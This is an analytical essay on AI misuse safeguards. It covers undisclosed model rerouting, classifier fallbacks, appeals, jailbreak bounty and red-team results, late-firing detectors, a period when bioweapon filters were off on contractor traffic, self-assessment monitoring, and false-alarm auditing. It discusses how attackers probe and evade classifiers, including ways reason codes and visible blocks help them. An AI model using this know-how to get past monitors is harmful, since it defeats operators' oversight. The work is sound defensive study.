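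A log is useful even without a prominent notice, but only if users think to read it. In *Ask HN* (2026), a user of OpenAI's programming tool Codex describes working with GPT-5.3-Codex one day in February when it suddenly became slower and felt different. He turned on the tool's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. At the time, OpenAI was still planning to add notices of its cybersecurity rerouting to all its Codex products, according to a message quoted on its developer forum under *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*. By the end of April, both the command-line tool and the app displayed a notice, according to Vaughan.

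### Undisclosed model switching in ChatGPT

OpenAI had already faced a larger dispute over model switching in September 2025. That switching was meant mainly to improve how ChatGPT responded to vulnerable people, rather than to stop attackers. On 2 September, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Reece (2025), who welcomed the change on his blog, quoted OpenAI's explanation that this would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected".

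On 27 September, users discovered that the switching had begun. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, an account by an outside critic, describes ChatGPT data that showed some messages going to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. The next day, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that the company was testing a safety routing system. He said that the system chose a model for each message, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT "will tell you which model is active when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

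Many paying subscribers were angry that OpenAI had overridden their choice of model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "UI theater". Users could not turn the routing off. Its scope also seemed to have grown. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first described it as a safeguard for acute distress, but Turley now spoke of sensitive and emotional topics in general. Someone writing about an ordinary breakup could reasonably wonder whether their messages would be rerouted.

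OpenAI had announced the policy in advance, as Anthropic later did in its system card, but a general announcement doesn't tell users which of their own messages the system has acted on. Offering to name the model when asked doesn't solve this, because users who don't suspect a switch have no reason to ask.

Anthropic's argument about probing also gives OpenAI little reason to hide these switches. Most people in distress aren't trying to get past a classifier, and OpenAI presented the other model as a better source of help, so most users would gain little by avoiding the switch. A few might, such as someone looking for a method of suicide. A better argument for discretion, which Turley did not make, is that a prominent message saying the system has detected distress could feel like a rejection at a very bad moment. A small label naming the model would mostly avoid this and still let the user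 see the change.

OpenAI later reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. OpenAI attributes this to an update of ChatGPT's default model, so the figure doesn't measure the benefit of routing or show whether telling users would have reduced that benefit.

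### Notices, reason codes and logs

The simplest remedy is a notice in the conversation, such as the one Anthropic's apps now show after a fallback. Anthropic's API gives developers a reason code that their software can read, such as "frontier_llm" for a flagged request about frontier AI development. OpenAI told developers that its API would return the error code "cyber_policy" if the company temporarily withdrew a customer's access to GPT-5.3-Codex over suspicious activity.

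A reason code helps an innocent developer work out what to change, but it also shows an attacker which classifier he has to get past. Anthropic's categories are so broad, though, that an attacker could usually guess the category from his own request. A more detailed reason, such as the phrase that raised the score most, would be more useful to both of them. An operator could limit this detail to vetted customers.

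These codes reach the company that built the software, which may not pass them on. A patient who uses a health app built on Fable 5 could get an answer from Opus without knowing it, unless the app displays the model's name. To inform every user, the operator would have to require its customers to show a notice.

Logs can have gaps too. When Anthropic's API falls back to another model, it normally adds a marker to the response that names both models and the reason. If sticky routing then keeps the conversation on the fallback model, later responses contain no marker because there was no refusal on those turns. The developer has to check the usage record to see which model answered. A researcher who counted only the markers would underestimate how often the weaker fallback model had answered.

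An operator worried about probing could also delay telling users, for example by listing the week's flags in a report every Monday. An attacker would then have to wait days to learn whether a new wording had worked. But honest users might rely on a weakened answer in the meantime, so a delay would suit a fallback to a competent model much better than a deliberate reduction in quality.

### Refunds and appeals

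If a customer asks for an expensive model and gets a cheaper one, it seems fair to charge the lower price, as Anthropic does for API customers with fallback. Opus 4.8 costs half as much as Fable 5, so a 2,000-token answer costs 5 cents instead of 10. Under the hidden safeguard, Fable 5 itself would have written the weakened answer, so customers would presumably have paid full price.

Switching models also costs money. The API can store a processed conversation to make the next turn cheaper, but the fallback model can't use the first model's stored version. At the rates Anthropic used to calculate costs in its system card, storing a 100,000-token conversation for Opus 4.8 costs about 63 cents, while reading a stored one costs 5 cents. Anthropic gives customers a credit for this extra cost, but according to its *Fallback credit*, the credit doesn't apply to requests sent in batches or to refusals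 from Haiku 5.5.

The credit doesn't cover the charge for the refused request. A wrongly flagged AI researcher who sends 100,000 new tokens pays $1 for the refusal, then at least 50 cents for Opus 4.8 to read the same text. She would have saved money by choosing Opus 4.8 first. Anthropic could refund the charge when a review finds that the flag was wrong, which would preserve most of the charge's deterrent effect.

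That would require some form of appeal, and existing procedures mostly cover decisions about whole accounts. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how users can contest a ban or a warning, or request a review if the company has paused their organization. OpenAI's *Why did I receive a warning about my account* describes a similar process for warnings. For a single flagged request, Anthropic directs users to a feedback button. Their feedback may improve the classifier, but Anthropic doesn't promise them a decision.

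Few people appeal even account bans, and few appeals succeed. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), the company banned about 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. It received about 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or 3% of the number of appeals. Most bans may have been correct, but reviewers could also have rarely changed their minds, or many wrongly banned people could have opened another account instead of appealing.

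A full appeal for every flagged query would be slow and expensive, and most users would rather reword their question than wait for a reviewer. It makes more sense to review patterns of flags than individual ones. Someone like Famulare, whose sessions the system kept flagging from the first message, could ask for one decision covering all the flags. The reviewer would have a log of the earlier flags and could correct the classifier or grant an exemption.

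## Testing the whole system and running it after release

Complaints and appeals reveal mistakes only after they have harmed users. An operator can find many of these mistakes before release, but it has to test the model, the detector and the action together, because each can pass its own test while the combination fails.

Anthropic's over-refusal test for Fable 5 could not detect when a classifier mistakenly sent a harmless prompt to another model. The company gave its models harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and counted how many each declined. Through the API, Fable 5 declined only 0.01%, compared with 0.35% for Opus 4.8. In the same week, Fable 5 was handing elementary biology questions over to Opus 4.8, but the test counted a mistakenly flagged prompt as a success whenever Opus 4.8 answered it. Adding the claude.ai system prompt raised Fable 5's refusal rate to 0.49%, so nearly all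 the refusals on the test prompts came from the system prompt.

Tests of alignment have a similar gap. In its launch announcement, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. In the system card, it more carefully treats Fable 5's behaviour as "a mixture of the behavior of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8". The share of responses from Opus 4.8 varies by user, from most of them for a security researcher to almost none for a novelist, so a test of either model alone describes only some users' experience.

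### Running each task three ways

To measure what the per-query layer does, an operator needs three scores on the same tasks: one for the strong model without safeguards, one for the fallback model alone, and one for the complete system. It can then calculate how much of the strong model's lead survives:

share of lead kept = (complete system − fallback model) / (strong model − fallback model)

This share should be close to 100% for harmless work and close to zero for the targeted work. Anthropic published all three scores for several tests of ordinary computer work. In the two SWE-bench tests, a model has to solve real software engineering problems, and in OSWorld-Verified it has to operate a computer.

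| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | 80.0% | 69.2% | 97% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | 95.0% | 88.6% | 93% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 30% |

On the first three tests, the safeguards cost programmers almost nothing. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 fell back in only 20.9% of trials but lost 70% of its lead. If the other trials were unaffected, the whole drop of 3.7 points came from the trials that fell back:

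loss per affected trial = 3.7 / 0.209 = about 18 points

This loss is surprisingly large. Opus 4.8 scored only 5.3 points below Mythos 5 across the whole test, so substituting Opus 4.8 for Mythos 5 in a typical fifth of the trials should have lowered the overall score by about 1.1 points.

The classifiers may have flagged tasks on which Mythos 5 has an unusually large lead over Opus 4.8. The handover may also hurt performance, since Opus 4.8 must finish work another model began, and its own safeguards may block some of that work. Anthropic could investigate this by comparing the two models on the flagged tasks alone, because Opus 4.8 attempted the same 89 tasks, but the system card reports only overall scores.

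Chance could also explain much of the loss. Each model made 445 attempts, five per task. If those attempts were independent, the 3.7-point gap would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. The true margin is probably smaller because both models attempted the same tasks, but the 18-point figure is still a rough estimate.

An average over all users would hide even a loss of this size. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards at launch, so if each of those sessions lost 18 points, the average over all sessions would fall by less than one point.

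Anthropic published no score for the complete system on some harmless tasks. In ProgramBench, a model must rebuild a program from its compiled binary and documentation. Anthropic left Fable 5 out because the classifiers block the test's core task. Mythos 5 passed 84–93% of the hidden checks and Opus 4.8 passed 79–88%, so a Fable 5 user whose requests always fell back to Opus 4.8 would get results about five points below those of Mythos 5. The system card's summary also has no Fable 5 score for BioMysteryBench, a biology test. On its harder problems, Mythos 5 scored 46.1% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%. This omission is unfortunate because false alarms affected biologists most at launch.

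### What a late flag lets through

Anthropic published hacking scores for the two models but not for the complete system. It argued that Fable 5 gives no more help than Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fired consistently in every hacking test.

The best evidence for this comes from ExploitBench, where the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The test covers 41 flaws and allows up to 300 turns per attempt. Each attempt can earn up to 16 milestones, from triggering a crash to taking full control of the program. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 milestones when the test software prompted it to continue after it stopped early, and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56.

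A detection rate of 99.3% is excellent, but an average delay of 27 turns weakens Anthropic's argument. Opus 4.8 can build on what the stronger model wrote before the flag, so the complete system might reach more milestones than Opus 4.8 could alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many milestones the model had reached when the classifiers fired, so the size of this effect is unknown, though it may well be small, since 27 turns is only 9% of the budget.

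Some flags could also have come much later than the average. A mean of 27 turns is possible even if 17% of the flagged attempts ran for 150 turns or more, provided the classifiers caught the others almost immediately. An operator should report how late the slowest flags came, as well as the average.

How much a delay matters depends on the kind of harm. An unfinished exploit may be of little use, so stopping the model at turn 27 could prevent most of the damage. But if an agent is copying files out of a company's network, every turn before the flag may cause a loss that the operator can't undo. For tasks like this, the system could hold back risky actions until the slower classifier has checked the conversation. Honest users would be delayed only when the lightweight first stage sent their conversation to the slower classifier.

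### Attacking the guarded model

ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in building an exploit, not how well someone can get past its safeguards, so it says little about determined attackers. For its robustness tests, Anthropic chose hacking tasks that models at the level of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If a tester failed, the likely cause was then the safeguards rather than a lack of ability in the model. The main results were:

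| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated red-teamer | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step work, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
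| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one strategy | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, none universal |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single request answered |

The private bounty's 2,000 attempts produced no successes, which is very little evidence of better security. In the public bounty, two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded. At that rate, 2,000 attempts would produce 0.04 successes on average, so finding none was almost certain even if Fable 5 was no harder to attack.

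The public bounty involved far more work, but on a different model with a different activation probe. Participants in the bounties had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in the conversation after being blocked. Real attackers can often do both. Anthropic acknowledges all these limits.

The automated red-teamer could go back and retry, so its 5% success rate is in some ways the more informative result. Anthropic argues that this rate doesn't indicate a significant weakness because some tasks were simple and dual-use. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it without knowing which tasks the red-teamer completed.

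On single questions, the last partner tried known jailbreaks and had no success, while the AI Security Institute developed its own and succeeded within hours. Testing with a fixed set of public attacks mainly shows whether the developer has dealt with attacks it could already have studied. The institute's results were interim. It continued testing after the release and was changing its attack in a way it thought might work on long tasks.

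Anthropic expected its safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts, not to be unbreakable. It promised to update them quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. The speed of repair is therefore part of the protection. Suppose that attackers need D days to find a new universal jailbreak after each repair, and that the operator needs R days to notice and fix it. The safeguards are then open for this share of the time:

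R / (D + R)

If attackers take 20 days to find each new working method and the operator takes 2 days to respond, attackers have a working method about 9% of the time. If the operator takes 20 days to respond, that rises to half the time. Testing before release can help estimate how long attackers will take, but the operator's response time depends on how well it monitors the system after release.

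### False alarms at launch and the corrections since

Anthropic admits that it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch Fable 5 sooner, and it promised to improve precision later. Users soon noticed the result, for example with the journalist's question about protein and Famulare's greeting.

The July classifier made false alarms more common in ordinary programming, but the later changes mostly went the other way. In Anthropic's own tests, the August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, and Fable 5.2 later had about 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. If these reductions can be combined, about 9% of the original biology flags remain:

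0.15 × 0.60 = 0.09

For cybersecurity, two successive drops of about 60% would leave about 16% of the original level. Both results are rough, because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different units.

These reductions are large enough to matter to users, but Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 also describes that model and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall hacking abilities of any models the company had released. Anthropic was therefore narrowing its safeguards while missed attacks were becoming more dangerous. A classifier that is as accurate as before can still leave users and outsiders less protected, because an attacker who gets past it can now use a more capable model.

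Before replacing a classifier, an operator can run the old and new versions on the same stored traffic and examine only the queries on which they disagree. Suppose the new version would release 3,000 queries that the old one flagged, and reviewers find nothing harmful in a random sample of 300. The operator can then be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the released queries, or 30, are harmful.

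This may be good enough for mild insults, but 30 requests for help with a weapon would be unacceptable. In that case, reviewers should read all 3,000, which is still far less work than reading the full traffic. The operator should also repeat its attack tests, since stored traffic contains only the disguises people have already tried.

### When the detector isn't running

Even an accurate classifier has no effect on traffic that never reaches it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure. Anthropic first deployed models with its biological-weapons safeguards in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers.

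About 50,000 people had this access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but in many cases too weakly to stop even the less skilled attackers in the CB-1 scenario. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the model, which makes the gap more serious than if they had only graded fixed answers.

The cause was a setting that Anthropic intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so there was no record of what the classifiers would have flagged. The company had to go back to the raw transcripts to look for misuse.

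Counting flags might have revealed the problem. At the 0.05% flag rate of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* shadow deployment, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags. Contractors' conversations may differ considerably from ordinary traffic, but zero flags should still have led someone to investigate.

Each day, an operator can send a harmless test message through every route, written so that the classifier must flag it. If no flag appears in the log, something is broken. Watching for routes without flags isn't enough on its own, because a new or rarely used route may have none for innocent reasons. The test has to include internal tools and contractor platforms, which teams may exempt from normal checks for convenience.

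### Checking conversations after the answer

Real-time detectors have to be fast, and most of Anthropic's cover only a few fields. In October 2026, the company described a broader check that runs after the model has answered. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain that the system adds a short hidden instruction after each response, asking Claude to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then produces a compact record containing:

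- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request
- the kind of harm
- a priority score for human review
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The user doesn't see this exchange, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

Self-assessment needs little computation because of the KV cache, which stores intermediate results as a model processes text. Claude already has the conversation in its cache, so it processes only the instruction and writes a few more tokens, whereas a separate classifier has to process the whole conversation again. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, puts the extra computation at less than 2%. Anthropic's latest cascade for weapons questions adds about as little computation, but self-assessment covers many more kinds of misuse.

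At a false-positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier gave high priority. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, not the share of all misuse caught. The test leaves out harmful conversations that both systems miss, and it counts a correct flag as a false positive if the stronger classifier missed the conversation.

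A rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking users, but it is easier to accept here because self-assessment doesn't block anything. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that it sends conversations for further investigation while the real-time safeguards continue to run. According to 凤凰网, the system groups each day's flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. A user therefore usually loses only some privacy from a single mistaken flag.

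Keeping the flags hidden is also more useful than blocking on them. In a test of self-assessment as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which messages triggered it and try again. Offline review doesn't reveal this to them. It also doesn't change the answers wrongly flagged users get, unlike Anthropic's original hidden safeguard on AI development. But real attackers get their answers too, so this method suits misuse that continues for days better than a single catastrophic request.

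#### How Anthropic trained it

In the first of two training stages, Claude Mythos Preview applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote assessments, which the researchers used as examples to train other Claude models. Only errors in the assessments counted towards the loss, so the models learned to judge harmful conversations without also learning to write them.

In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded the models for assessments with the correct format and verdict. It also scored each assessment's harm category, subcategory, and judgment of whether Claude had refused, as well as how close its priority score came to the teacher's.

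Larger models learned the task much better. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the smallest of four models caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%. The 96% figure is well above the 78% for Fable 5, so the two probably come from different tests. Models trained without any examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud still caught more than 80% of the fraud cases. They seem to have applied existing knowledge of fraud instead of learning a fixed list, which is useful when a new kind of misuse appears.

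#### Whether a model can judge its own conversation

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that Claude's self-assessment isn't independent. An attacker who has persuaded Claude to cooperate may still be influencing it when it assesses the conversation. A separate classifier may understand the conversation less well, but the attacker hasn't been interacting with it.

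This is a good objection, but it doesn't make self-assessment useless. The adapter experiment with Mistral-7B showed that a model can recognise harm in a request it would answer. However, Mistral judged those prompts separately, whereas Claude has to judge a conversation in which it has already cooperated. The most useful figure would be the detection rate for conversations in which Claude complied, because those are where the attack worked.

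O'Shei expects companies to combine self-assessment with controls that the model can't override, and Anthropic still uses separate classifiers. Results since June support using both. Anthropic used self-assessment to find more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single API customer, which it reported to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also helped the company find a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for large-scale romance and investment scams. Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment found some large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, and that its results helped improve the company's other classifiers.

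Two detectors also let an operator estimate how much misuse both have missed. Suppose that reviewers confirm 60 harmful conversations flagged by the live classifier and 50 flagged by self-assessment, with 40 in both groups. The live classifier caught 40 of the 50 that self-assessment found, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all harmful conversations, the total would be:

60 / 0.8 = 75

The two detectors found 70 between them, so about five remain undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It works only if the detectors make independent mistakes. An activation probe and self-assessment both depend on the main model, so they may miss the same conversations, and then more than five would remain.

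### Auditing false alarms without labelling them all

Once a system has produced thousands of flags, reviewers have to find out which were mistakes. Reading a random sample is the right way to estimate precision, but it may waste their time on correct flags if the operator wants false alarms to retrain its classifier.

In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026) developed a method that ranks alarms so that the most likely false ones come first. They studied monitors that read an AI agent's actions and tool use. Across four combinations of dataset and monitor, between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms were false. The monitors often gave false and real alarms similar scores, so changing the threshold to remove false alarms would have removed real ones too.

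The method compares a large set of unlabeled alarms with a small set of actions that the monitor accepted and people confirmed as safe. Machine-learning researchers call this positive-unlabeled learning. "Positive" here means safe, because the method looks for safe cases among the alarms.

A program trained to separate the confirmed safe cases from the alarms, so that it can pick the alarms that look safest, mostly learns to copy the monitor. Its safe examples are all cases that the monitor easily classified as safe, so they don't represent the harder safe cases that cause false alarms. For example, if the monitor flags every agent that deletes a file, the safe set may contain no deletions, and the new program will learn to flag them too.

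Yan and colleagues reduce this problem in four steps:

1. They train a classifier to predict whether the monitor raised an alarm. They then move the internal representation of each confirmed safe case towards the boundary between accepted and flagged cases, so that it resembles a borderline case.
2. They train a program to rank safe cases above alarms, but weaken this pressure for alarms that are plausibly safe. Otherwise, training would keep pushing the false alarms down the list.
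3. They train several such programs, take each alarm's median position across their rankings, and train one final program to reproduce the common order.
4. They adjust the order using similarities between the alarms and the safe cases, and among the alarms themselves.

The first step doesn't fully trust the moved example. It combines two scores:

reference score = (1 − λ) × score of original case + λ × score of moved case

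The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the method has to move a case a long way. If the original case scores 0.9, the moved case scores 0.5 and λ is 0.25, the reference score is 0.8. In the second step, each alarm has a protection weight q, and training multiplies the pressure on the alarm by 1 − q. An alarm with a q of 0.8 gets a fifth of the usual pressure.

The method's average AUPRC was 0.6444, which is 5 to 17 percentage points higher than eight other methods of this type. AUPRC is higher when more false alarms appear near the top of the list. A random order would score about the same as the share of alarms that are false, which is between 0.39 and 0.58 here. The ranking is clearly better than chance, but reviewers would still find many real alarms near the top.

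When there was time to review only 5% of the alarms, the method found 33.3% more false alarms than the strongest competitor. The four sets contain 510 alarms, so 5% is about 26. If the researchers tested on all 510, the method found at most about seven more false alarms than the competitor. That is promising for a first attempt, but the difference is too small to show that the method would work as well on a company's traffic.

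An operator should use the ranking only to decide which alarms people review first. Automatically dismissing the alarms that look safest would help an attacker who has learned to look harmless. Yan and colleagues avoid this by leaving every original alarm in place. The operator also needs to review some alarms at random to estimate how many are false overall, because the top of the list contains more false alarms than the rest. For example, it might review 50 alarms from the top of the list and 50 chosen at random. If 30 of the random alarms were false, it could estimate that 60% of all alarms are false, give or take about 14 percentage points.

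Customers can provide labels too. On 23 November, Anthropic opened a public beta of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which looks for misuse across many requests. Abdullahi explains in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer stores its own conversations and its security team reviews the flagged ones. The team then reports back to Anthropic, which receives information about the flags but can't read the conversations.

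A hospital's security team can tell immediately whether an odd request came from a researcher or a stolen account, which an outside reviewer might never learn. Letting customers review their own flags should therefore work well against intruders and rogue employees. It is much weaker if the customer itself is misusing the model, since the reviewers may be the people who caused the flags.

### Signs that targeting is failing

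An operator can watch for these signs, by route, model version and group of users as well as in total:

| Sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A route produces no flags for days | The detector or its log is off | Whether a test message triggers a flag |
| Flags jump after a model update | The probe no longer matches the model | The new probe's scores on old labelled examples |
| One account triggers flags on the first turn of most sessions | Stored text or a tool description sets off the classifier | Everything the model reads before the user's message |
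| Reviewers clear almost every alarm on one subject | The definition is too broad, or the classifier reacts to a harmless word | Whether those requests actually break the written policy |
| Flags fall sharply after an update | The classifier improved, or it now misses more attacks | The released queries and a new round of attack tests |
| Flags arrive later in long tasks | Users are splitting up harmful work | How far the model had got when the classifier fired |
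| Blocked users succeed after a few rewordings | The classifier depends on particular phrases | Groups of similar requests from the same account |
| Offline checks keep finding misuse that the live detector missed | The first stage passes a whole type of attack as harmless | The first-stage scores for those conversations |
| Harmless tasks do worse after a fallback than with the weaker model alone | The handover loses or confuses work | The same tasks with the weaker model from the start |
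| The fallback model completes many flagged harmful tasks | It has become too capable, or its own safeguards are weak | Whether another fallback model or a refusal would be safer |
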